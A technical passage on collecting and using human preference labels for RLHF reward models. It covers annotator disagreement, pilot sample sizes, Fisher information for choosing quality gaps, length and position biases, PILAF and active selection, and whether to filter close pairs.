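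In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated how often annotators disagree about which response is better, using individual labels from two datasets. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. Leaving aside pairs on which all the annotators had only slight preferences or none, annotators disagreed on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

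These figures overstate the number of contested pairs, because random error also produces dissent. At a gap of 2, four labellers with identical preferences would fail to agree unanimously on 40% of pairs. The same study also reports a stricter count, of pairs where at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the other. These made up 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Chance is a less plausible explanation for these disagreements, although one careless label could still put a pair in this group.

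Zhang and colleagues also read samples of the disagreements and classified the likely causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Formatting, personal taste in creative writing and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation were also frequent. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. A case could have several causes, and they inferred these from the texts without asking the annotators.

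Labellers can disagree about a pair because of which models produced it. If two models typically write responses that differ in length and formatting, labellers' preferences will often vary by taste, even if the models are equally capable. A fall in agreement after a developer changes the models therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the quality gaps between responses have narrowed.

Graded labels from several people help to distinguish near ties from contested pairs without a retest. Scores of −1, −1, 1 and 1 suggest a near tie, while −3, −3, 3 and 3 suggest a contested pair, though both sets average zero. In preparing *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair. They then discarded the 10% of pairs on which even these labels were more than two points apart, which removed many contested pairs. They also discarded the 22% with a rounded average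 of zero, which were mostly near ties.

These steps raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large differences most. Like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The higher figure describes the data that remained after the team removed disagreement, so 0.489 is the useful figure for planning a new collection.

A careful labeller can still give unstable answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 25 of these, they judged that the content gave people no real basis for a preference. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they thought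 that people had formed a view on the spot and stressed different considerations each time, as with a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how common either kind is among all ratings.

Consistency checks can miss differences in how labellers interpret the instructions, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive, and both may apply their interpretation consistently. The response pair then looks contested, although clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement. The simplest way to check whether interpretations differ is to ask a few labellers to explain their choices.

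A developer also should not automatically remove people who change their answers. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Such a filter therefore changes which views the data represents, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether it improves the reward model.

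### Planning a pilot

Before ordering a full batch, a developer can run a pilot that covers every type of pair it is considering, such as same-policy pairs, pairs from two checkpoints and best-of-N pairs. Two people label each pair, and the developer randomises the order of the responses separately for each person. The developer then reports agreement for each type, because an overall average would hide the differences between types, and gives each figure both with and without indifferent answers.

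The number of pairs depends on how precise the rate has to be. For an agreement rate A and a margin of error m at 95% confidence,

number of pairs = 1.96² × A × (1 − A) / m²

If A = 73%, a margin of 3 percentage points requires about 840 pairs, or 1,680 labels. At $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the labels cost between about $170 and $1,200 in total. A margin of 5 points requires about 300 pairs.

Comparing agreement on two types of pair can require a larger pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% agreement, a pilot needs around 1,250 pairs of each type. For the difference between 65% and 80% that Stiennon and colleagues found among their researchers, about 135 of each are enough. These calculations treat the pairs as independent and the labellers as interchangeable. If the same two people label all 840 pairs, the result is precise for them but may not hold for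 other labellers, so it is better to divide the work among many people.

The pilot should include about 300 repeats, in which the same labeller sees a pair again after several days with the two responses in reverse order. How often labellers repeat their own choice can then be compared with how often different labellers agree. With 300 pairs behind each rate, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 7 points, so only substantial differences in taste will show up. A few pairs of identical responses help to catch labellers who aren't reading, provided the form lets them answer that the two are the same.

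After the pilot, the developer can keep measuring agreement during normal collection. In the summarisation project, most comparisons had only one label, but 10% to 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. If two people label 15% of the pairs in a batch of 5,600, the developer gets the 840 double-labelled pairs needed for a margin of error of 3 points.

Every batch should also include an anchor comparison, made up of pairs from the same two sources each time. Stiennon and colleagues used supervised samples and human references this way to watch for drift. New samples from these sources are better than repeated texts, which labellers may remember. An anchor is most sensitive when labellers prefer each source about half the time, because a change in their standards will barely move the rate if they already prefer one source 95% of the time.

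With 400 anchor pairs per batch and a preference rate near 50%, the rate has to change by about 7 points between two batches before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Slower drift shows only as a trend over several batches. The developer should track agreement on the anchor pairs as well as the preference rate. If agreement falls on both the anchor pairs and the policy's own pairs, the labellers or their instructions have probably changed. If it falls only on the policy's own pairs, the policy's responses have probably become more alike or now differ on matters of taste. The repeats can help to show which.

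## Choosing the quality gap that makes a label most informative

Labellers agree most on pairs with wide quality gaps, but those aren't necessarily the pairs whose labels improve a reward model most. If 98 people in 100 would choose response A, a label from one of them adds little. A label on a near tie is harder to predict and could add more, unless the labeller is choosing at random. Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much a label adds, shows that the best gap depends on how else the two responses differ.

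### How much one label narrows things down

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. If a small change in the quantity would make the observed data much less likely, the data carry a lot of information about it. Information adds up over independent labels. With many labels, the standard error of a good estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information, so quadrupling the information halves the error.

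Suppose we want to estimate the quality gap between two responses, and p is the Bradley–Terry probability that a labeller prefers response A. The slope of p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), and the variance of the label is also p(1 − p). Fisher information is the squared slope divided by the variance, so it equals p(1 − p) too. It peaks at 0.25 when the responses are equally good and falls to about 0.05 at a gap of 3 in log-odds.

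A reward model doesn't estimate each gap separately. Its parameters affect the scores of all responses, so a label helps to the extent that it pins down those parameters. Feng and colleagues prove a lemma for PILAF, their sampling method, that gives each label's contribution, leaving aside a weight for each prompt:

information from one label = p(1 − p) × g gᵀ, where g = ∇r(A) − ∇r(B)

The gradient ∇r(A) lists, for each parameter, how much A's score would change if that parameter increased slightly. In a model with one parameter, g gᵀ is the squared difference between the two gradients. With more parameters, it is a matrix that also shows which combination of parameters the label helps to estimate.

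A tie maximises p(1 − p) but does not increase g. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend pairs of similar quality whose gradients differ widely. Two near-duplicates have almost the same gradient, so a label on them carries almost no information, even if labellers split evenly.

### Two answers from one formula

With g fixed, near ties are worth most. The answer changes if the gap can only grow along with the difference between the responses. Take a reward model with a single feature, such as the number of correct and relevant facts in a response, and let each fact add θ to the reward. If the responses differ by d facts, the gap is θd and g is simply d, so

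information about θ = d² σ(θd) σ(−θd)

Suppose a labeller picks the better response with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θd)), where d is the quality gap and θ is labellers' sensitivity to it. A label's Fisher information about θ is then d²p(1 − p). A larger gap increases d² but makes the label more predictable, which reduces p(1 − p). The product is largest when θd × tanh(θd/2) = 2, which holds at θd ≈ 2.4. At that gap, about 92% of labellers choose the better response.

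| Quality gap | Labellers who choose the better response | Information when g is fixed (tie = 100) | Information when the gap grows with d (peak = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 94 | 13 |
| 1 | 73% | 79 | 45 |
| 2 | 88% | 42 | 96 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 31 | 100 |
| 3 | 95% | 18 | 93 |
| 4 | 98% | 7 | 64 |

The peak in the last column is broad, with any gap between 1.6 and 3.4 giving at least 80% of the maximum. But the best d depends on θ, which the labels are supposed to measure. The best pair differs by six facts if each fact adds 0.4 to the reward, but by two if each adds 1.2. So a developer needs a rough estimate of θ before choosing pairs this way.

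Real responses differ in many ways at once, and the differences can cancel. Suppose one response is more accurate, the other is clearer, and labellers split evenly. Their labels are useful for estimating how much clarity people will trade for accuracy, but not the overall scale of the reward, because doubling the weights on both features would still predict an even split. For estimating the scale, the one-feature calculation applies again, and gaps near 2.4 are best.

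The scale of the rewards doesn't affect which response ranks higher, so a developer who uses the reward model only for best-of-N sampling can ignore it. It matters in policy training because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty β.

When a developer has a simpler question, such as whether labellers like a feature at all, a wider gap is always more informative. Xing gives the average evidence per label for distinguishing a gap of z from a gap of −z as z × tanh(z/2), which keeps growing with z. A label at a gap of 4 provides about 30 times as much evidence as one at a gap of 0.5.

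### Are near ties mostly noise?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, labellers often disagree on close pairs, and p(1 − p) already accounts for that disagreement. The usual objection to near ties, that their labels are mostly noise, therefore holds only if there is some further source of error, such as labellers who sometimes don't read the responses.

Suppose labellers answer completely at random on 10% of pairs. The probability of choosing A becomes p′ = 0.9p + 0.05, and the information about the gap becomes

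[0.9 p(1 − p)]² / [p′(1 − p′)]

Guessing reduces the information in a label by 19% at a tie and by 43% at a gap of 2.4. The loss is greater at wide gaps because the information there comes largely from how often labellers choose the worse response. At a gap of 2.4, they choose it on about 8 pairs in 100 without guessing and on 12 or 13 with guessing, and 5 of those choices are guesses.

Random error therefore favours narrower gaps. In the one-feature case, it lowers the best gap from 2.4 to about 2.0. These figures assume that the training procedure accounts for guessing. The standard loss doesn't, so training with it would underestimate a true gap of 2.4 as about 1.9, although the estimate for a tie would still be zero.

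Labellers may well guess more often when two responses look equally good. But if they guess on 10% of pairs with a quality gap of 2.4, they would have to guess on about 58% of ties before a label on a tie became less informative than one at that gap. This assumes that the responses in both kinds of pair differ equally in other respects.

### When labellers share a habit

A shared habit is more damaging because it doesn't average out. Suppose labellers settle ties by length, and this adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the longer response. When two responses are equally good, they then choose the longer one 62% of the time. After 1,000 labels on such pairs, the estimated gap has a standard error of less than 0.07, so the reward model would score the longer response about 0.5 higher even though it is no better.

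At a gap of 2.4, the same habit of favouring longer responses rarely changes the result. When the shorter response is better, 87% of labellers still choose it. But wide gaps remove the bias only if labellers stop considering length once the better response is obvious. If length adds 0.5 to the log odds of choosing the longer response in every pair, a reward model will learn that preference at any gap. Xing proves that when a habit amounts to a fixed bonus for each response, Bradley–Terry scores can fit the biased choices perfectly, with the bonus added to the reward. A good fit to the labels is therefore not evidence that the labellers were unbiased.

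Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when most labellers choose correctly on every pair. In an example by Xing, the true rewards of responses A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers easily see why B is better than C but tend to miss what makes A better than either. Suppose they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons then ranks B above A, because B wins more often in total.

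Pairs whose differences are hard to see also carry little information. If labellers respond to only a tenth of the true quality gap, a label provides at most a hundredth of the information about that gap that it would provide for two equally good responses whose differences labellers fully took into account. Labellers split almost evenly on these hard-to-see pairs, so a developer who selects pairs with a predicted 50–50 split will collect them along with the real ties.

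Human votes depart somewhat, and systematically, from what a single score per model would predict. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 32 models from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, after removing ties and rarely compared pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds that A beats B and that B beats C must add up to the log odds that A beats C. Violations of this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. Noise alone produced a share that large in fewer than 1% of simulations.

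The departure is small, though, since using a single score per model loses only 0.0034 bits per vote, and part of that loss is sampling noise. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence weakened to a p-value of 0.06. The cause is also uncertain, because combining votes from different people on different prompts can produce the same pattern as uneven attention.

### Evidence on length and position

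*JudgmentBench* (2026) contains the closest human test of the effect of length. Annotators compared responses of deliberately different quality, and the better ones were usually longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker response in 300 pairs to reverse which response was longer, and returning annotators judged the new pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the original preference for the better response, beyond chance, was associated with length. For example, if annotators had chosen the better response 80% of the time, about 20 of the 30 percentage points above chance would be associated with length.

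The paper cautions that this need not be bias, because length and quality may be inherently related. Regenerating a response to change its length can also change its quality. The pairs were also not selected to be near ties. Still, if length matters this much when one response is meant to be better, it probably matters at least as much when the two are otherwise similar.

Average lengths suggest a weaker effect. In the human preference data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. The paper describes the length bias as consistent but modest. However, an average over a whole dataset can hide a stronger effect if most pairs contained responses of similar length, or if labellers favoured longer answers to some prompts and shorter answers to others.

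Position seems to matter less than length. Annotators in *HelpSteer2-Preference* chose the second response more often than the first, by 5.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues consider this gap small compared with the 25% to 75% reported for GPT-4 and Claude as judges, and it would correspond to only about 0.13 on the reward scale if position caused all of it. A habit shared by annotators could also explain some of the consistent preferences they found between responses with equal helpfulness scores.

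No published experiment seems to have varied response length on near ties alone. A developer could run one by taking pairs on which labellers split evenly, picking one response in each at random and padding it without adding content. If length had no effect, labellers would choose the padded response at most half the time. The test would need about 135 labels, each on a different pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 62%.

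### How PILAF draws its pairs

PILAF starts from the reward that the current policy itself implies under DPO, r = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], with the supervised model π₀ as the reference. Feng and colleagues use this reward to define two altered versions of the policy:

π⁺(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) e^r and π⁻(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) e^(−r)

The π⁺ version favours responses that training has already made more likely, which pushes it further from the reference model, while the π⁻ version moves back towards the reference. PILAF draws both responses from the current policy for half the prompts, and one each from π⁺ and π⁻ for the other half. Labellers then compare the two responses as usual.

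Sampling whole responses from π⁺ and π⁻ would be impractical, so PILAF adjusts the logits at each token instead. If h stands for the current policy's logits and h₀ for the reference model's,

logits of π⁺ = (1 + β)h − βh₀

logits of π⁻ = (1 − β)h + βh₀

With β = 0.1, the change at each token is small. For example, if two tokens' logits differ by 2 under the current policy and are equal under the reference model, then in a choice between them the current policy picks the leading token 88% of the time, π⁺ 90% and π⁻ 86%. These differences add up over a few hundred tokens. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so π⁺ and π⁻ are the same as the policy and PILAF has no effect.

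The lemma favours near ties, but PILAF doesn't seek them out. In the exact version of the method, the probability of drawing responses A and B together is proportional to

π(A) π(B) / [p(1 − p)]

with p calculated from the implied reward. Compared with ordinary sampling from the current policy, a pair with a predicted gap of 2.4 therefore becomes 3.3 times as common relative to a tie. Each wide-gap label carries less information, and PILAF collects more of them to make up for it. This correction brings reward learning into line with the policy's true objective: a step that improves the fit to the labels is then also, approximately, a step that raises the policy's true reward minus the KL penalty.

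The practical version of PILAF also simplifies by always drawing half of the pairs from π⁺ and π⁻. In theory, this share should depend on how much the implied reward varies between responses to the same prompt. If the implied reward is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the share should be e^(s²) / (1 + e^(s²)), which is 56% for s = 0.5 and 73% for s = 1. Using half is therefore accurate only when s is small.

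### What PILAF saved

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts from Bai and colleagues' dataset and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, in place of human labellers. They compared PILAF with three alternatives. Vanilla sampling draws both responses from the current policy. Best-of-N sampling pairs the best and worst of eight responses, ranked by the implied reward. Hybrid sampling draws one response from the policy and one from the reference model, and uses a modified loss.

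In iterative training, the researchers collected a full set of labels before each round and compared the methods in the second round. In online training, they collected new labels at every step. The objective in the table is the average reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, and higher is better.

| Method | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Iterative: objective | Online: reward | Online: KL | Online: objective |
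|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-N | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

PILAF has the best objective in both settings. In the online setting, its reward is only slightly higher than vanilla sampling's, but its policy stays much closer to the reference model. The hybrid method's online objective doesn't match the −8.07 calculated from its reward and KL divergence, but PILAF is ahead on either figure. In another test that started from an overfitted policy, PILAF again ended with a higher reward and a lower KL divergence than vanilla sampling.

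The reported saving comes from the iterative setting, where PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with around 40% less training. In this setting, all the labels for a round exist before training on them begins, so a developer would save 40% of the labels only by ordering fewer at the outset. PILAF also needs an average of three units of computation per pair instead of two, because π⁺ and π⁻ each require running both models. Generating 40% fewer pairs would therefore use only about 10% less computation than vanilla sampling.

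The stand-in labeller also made the test easier than human labellers would have. It chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, as PILAF's theory assumes, and its scores were also used to measure success. If those scores favoured long answers, a policy that learned to write long answers would have scored higher. Feng and colleagues name human labelling as a next step.

### Letting the model ask for labels

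PILAF changes how responses are generated, whereas active selection chooses which pairs of existing responses to send to labellers, usually updating the reward model after each batch. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes how the original RLHF method of 2017 did this by training several reward predictors and asking people about the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

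An average prediction of 50% can mean either that the predictors expect a close pair or that they disagree. If every predictor gives response A a 50% chance of being preferred, they agree that the pair is close. If half of them give it 90% and half give it 10%, at least half are badly wrong, and labels will help to show which.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules, using reward models as labellers. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and selected between 125 and 1,000. One rule chose the pairs closest to a predicted tie, and another chose the widest predicted gaps. The best results came from D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses the batch with the largest

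determinant of Σ d dᵀ p(1 − p)

Here d is the difference between the two responses' features in the reward model's last layer, and p is the model's current prediction. The determinant is large only if the batch provides information in every direction. If all the selected pairs differed only in length, it would be zero, because the labels would leave every other weight undetermined. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also worked better.

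When Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, every rule improved, and the near-tie rule improved most. This fits the lemma, because two responses of similar quality are often near copies if they answer the same prompt but have very different features if they answer different ones.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found stronger support for wide gaps. For each prompt, they chose two responses from a pool written by 30 models, using a language model as the judge. They used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. The table shows gains over the starting model. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

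| How the two responses were chosen | Policy, average gain on four tests | Reward model, gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely winner and likely loser (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Widest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 0.6B (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

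Wide quality gaps helped the policy a lot. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones. For the reward model, random selection was much closer to the best method. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than wide gaps when training reward models. DeltaQwen supports this, because it produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. It always labelled the larger model's response as the winner, so a reward model could fit the labels by recognising which model wrote each response.

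These results are consistent with the calculation for human labels. The judge scored each response separately and always preferred the one with the higher average, so the size of the gap can't be estimated from how often it chose a response. The Bradley–Terry calculation relies on people sometimes choosing the worse response. DPO also trains directly on the two responses, so pairing a strong answer with a weak one can help the policy even if the label was easy to predict.

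Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for near ties because they set a different goal, which is to identify the better response in every pair. On its own, a pair with a gap of 0.2 would need about 270 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time, whereas a pair with a gap of 2 needs three. A reward model needs fewer because it can learn about one pair from another. Their selection rule asks next about the pair with the highest value of

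priority = margin of error − |estimated gap|

If the estimated gap is 3 with a margin of error of 2, the priority is −1 and the pair needs no more labels. If the estimate is 0.3 with a margin of 0.8, the priority is 0.5. A rule based only on the margin of error would label the first pair again. Zhao and Jun show that such a rule can need many more labels than theirs when each pair depends on its own parameter. With one pair that has a gap of 0.1 and 99 that have gaps of 1, the rule based on margins of error needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

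### Tests on human labels

Zhao and Jun tested their rule on Bai and colleagues' existing human labels, revealing labels in batches of 50 for the pairs the rule selected. These labels led to more accurate predictions of held-out labels than those selected by five alternatives. Choosing only the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps gave slow progress at first, probably because the early estimates were poor, but later caught up. In a synthetic test, this near-tie rule did much worse than the others because the near ties all differed in the same direction, so their labels gave little information about other directions.

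This result comes from replaying old labels, which limits what we can conclude from it. Each pair had one fixed label, and the held-out labels came from the same labelling project, so a reward model would score higher if it learned the labellers' shared habits.

Other recent methods identify uncertainty in different ways. *ActiveDPO* (2025) measures it in the policy's implied reward, and so favours responses unlike those people have already labelled. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) adapt the Swiss tournament, in which players usually meet opponents with similar records, and add an estimate of how much each comparison would reveal. They report that their method clearly beats others when the labelling budget is small.

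A less encouraging result comes from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which compares sequences of actions in simulated control tasks instead of text. In its main experiments, artificial labels always favoured the sequence with the higher reward, and the proposed active method matched or beat other algorithms in most tasks. When the researchers used crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better by choosing pairs actively than by choosing them at random, and all the methods predicted the labels poorly. The researchers designed their method for a single annotator and left extending it to several for future work.

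Differences between annotators could explain part of this failure. In the experiment with tilted bars, Xing found that the most sensitive participant's choices responded six times as strongly to the true gap as the least sensitive participant's. Information grows with the square of that sensitivity, so at a tie, one label from the most sensitive participant carried 36 times as much information as one from the least sensitive. A rule that treats all annotators alike does not account for these differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical overview that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, describes methods that choose the annotator and the pair together. It adds that nobody has fully studied how well the approximations behind such methods work for deep reward models.

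A developer can test active selection with little extra work by splitting an early batch of labels equally between pairs chosen at random and pairs chosen by the active selection rule. Both halves should use the same labellers and have near-duplicates removed. The developer then trains a reward model on each half and compares how well the two models predict labels on a separate random set of pairs. If the model trained on actively selected pairs predicts no better, random selection is preferable because it is simpler and leaves a dataset that is easier to reuse.

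## Checking what the reward model learns from the pairs

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which were not used in training. Its accuracy is the share of these pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred. Accuracy alone does not show how a model chooses, since one model might reach 65% by judging quality and another by favouring longer responses. Accuracy also depends on how consistently the labellers chose.

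### How accurate a reward model can be

Because people disagree, even a perfect reward model cannot predict every label. The best it can do is to pick, for each pair, the response that most labellers would choose. If two labellers from the same group judge each pair independently, their agreement rate limits how accurate this model can be:

agreement rate ≤ accuracy of a perfect model ≤ ½ + ½ √(2 × agreement rate − 1)

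Given the 72% agreement among the summarisation labellers, a perfect model would correctly predict the label on 72% to 83% of pairs. The upper limit applies when every pair is equally hard to judge, and the lower limit when every pair is either an exact tie or unanimous. A reward model that predicts labels as well as another labeller does may therefore still have room to improve.

Labels on near ties are the hardest to predict, so accuracy should fall as the gap narrows. *Llama 2* gives accuracy separately for each strength of preference that the labellers recorded:

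| Labeller's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On pairs rated "negligibly better", the helpfulness model did little better than chance. This may be because labellers disagree about such pairs. At a gap of 0.2, only 55% of labellers choose the better response, so no model could predict their labels much more than 55% of the time. The differences may also be real but too subtle for the model to detect. Collecting a second label on a sample of pairs from each row would help distinguish between these explanations, because higher agreement between the two labels would mean there was more for the model to learn.

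The table also shows why average accuracies from different datasets are hard to compare. If half of the test pairs were "significantly better" and half "negligibly better", the same helpfulness model would score about 68%. If only a tenth were "significantly better" and the rest "negligibly better", it would score about 57%.

Meta's developers argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. That makes sense while the policy still writes many poor responses. Once nearly all its responses are good, further improvement depends on the reward model distinguishing between similar ones, which it does least accurately.

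### Training on high, low or mixed agreement

Low accuracy on close pairs does not show whether a reward model should train on them. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They took comparisons labelled by more than one person and built four training sets of 2,000 each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced spread of agreement rates, and one random sample. In a low-agreement example, 22 people split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about planning a road trip. In a high-agreement example, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

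Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested the four models on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons. The model trained on the set with a spread of agreement rates improved fastest and became the most accurate. The model trained on the low-agreement set learned more slowly and ended clearly less accurate than the other three.

They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, which the models had not seen in training. The experts rated coherence (whether the summary is well organised), consistency (whether its facts match the article), fluency (whether the sentences are well written) and relevance (whether it selects the important content). The table gives Kendall rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means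 no relationship. The last row is for ROUGE-1, an automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
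| ROUGE-1, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The spread set gave the best results for coherence and relevance, which Gooding and Mansoor describe as the hardest qualities to measure automatically. However, its correlation with factual consistency was less than half that of the high-agreement set. An earlier version of the same model had the lowest consistency correlation of all four, at 0.22, so the weakness was not limited to one checkpoint. Labellers may agree most readily when one summary gets a fact wrong. If so, a set with fewer unanimous pairs would give the reward model fewer examples of factual errors to learn from. The random sample had the highest average correlation across the four qualities, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the spread and high-agreement sets.

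Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summarisation model, and measured success with three ROUGE scores. The spread set again gave the best result and the low-agreement set the worst, while the high-agreement set did not raise two of the three scores. This is weaker evidence about quality, because ROUGE scores often don't match human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labellers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, and about 50% on summaries from a model trained on human feedback.

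The experiment covers one task, and each result comes from a single set of 2,000 pairs. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set had nearly the same distribution of agreement as the spread set. Another draw could easily reverse the ranking of those two, but the failure of the low-agreement set is much clearer.

That failure is consistent with the earlier argument that labels on close pairs can be informative. The argument was about pairs that a developer expects to be close before anyone labels them. Some of those pairs will turn out to have a clear favourite, and the reward model learns from the labels that identify it. Gooding and Mansoor selected pairs after the votes were counted, so their low-agreement set contained no pairs with a clear favourite. When 22 people have split evenly, any one of their labels is effectively random, and all 22 together show only that the two summaries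 should score similarly.

### Should developers filter out close pairs?

Developers who find many weak preferences in a new batch may do better to keep them. Stiennon and colleagues generally got less accurate reward models when they removed labels below a confidence threshold they had worked out for each labeller, even though the models learned less from these labels than from the others. Leaving out the labellers with lower agreement rates did not help either.

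Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, recommend the opposite. They first train a reward model on all the pairs and use it to score both responses in each pair. The absolute difference between the two scores is the pair's "preference difference". They then keep the pairs with the largest differences and train a new reward model on them.

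They applied it to human labels from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, which had about 120,000 pairs available for reward modelling. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' answers with the responses people had preferred in the test set. The table gives the policies' win rates. For both the random and filtered subsets, it shows the best result among several sizes.

| Model and training method | All pairs | Random subset | Widest differences | Share of pairs kept by the filter |
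|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The filtered pairs beat random subsets by 6 to 11 percentage points. With 512 test prompts, each PPO win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and picking the best of several sizes inflates the results in both columns. Even so, an advantage in all four rows is unlikely to be luck. The main uncertainty is the use of GPT-4 as the judge, since its choices may differ from those of the people who labelled the pairs.

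The mathematical case for the filter is less convincing. Lin and colleagues compare the loss computed from one label per pair with the loss that many labels per pair would give. If p is the probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response, they derive

mean squared error = [Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E[(r(chosen) − r(rejected))²]

The first factor shrinks when p is high and varies little, which is the paper's reason for preferring wide and consistent differences. But multiplying the two factors treats p and the difference in scores as unrelated, although the paper defines p as σ of that difference. For a single pair, the squared error is (1 − p)² times the squared difference. This error is zero at a tie and greatest at a difference of about 1.3, so the formula gives no reason to remove ties.

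Labelling each pair once also reflects people's preferences accurately on average. If 70% of people prefer response A in each of 100 similar pairs, about 70 labels will favour A and 30 will favour B, so the average loss is about the same as if everyone had labelled every pair. Using one label per pair therefore adds noise that shrinks as more pairs are added, but no lasting bias.

Lin and colleagues report one further benefit. As they removed more of the narrow differences, the reward models' ordinary accuracy stayed about the same, but their "calibrated accuracy" (the average probability assigned to the response people chose) rose. This measure can rise simply because a model becomes more confident. For example, a model that is right on 70% of pairs scores 58% if it always gives the response it scores higher a 70% chance, which is correct calibration. If it always gives that response a 90%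 chance, it scores 66%, although it is now overconfident.

The two findings on filtering conflict less than they appear to. Stiennon and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy, while the clear gains in the later work were in the policy. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that accuracy rises by 1.1 points with each doubling of the data, so losing 40% of the labels at random would lower it by about 0.8 points. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,000 test pairs, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a drop of that size.

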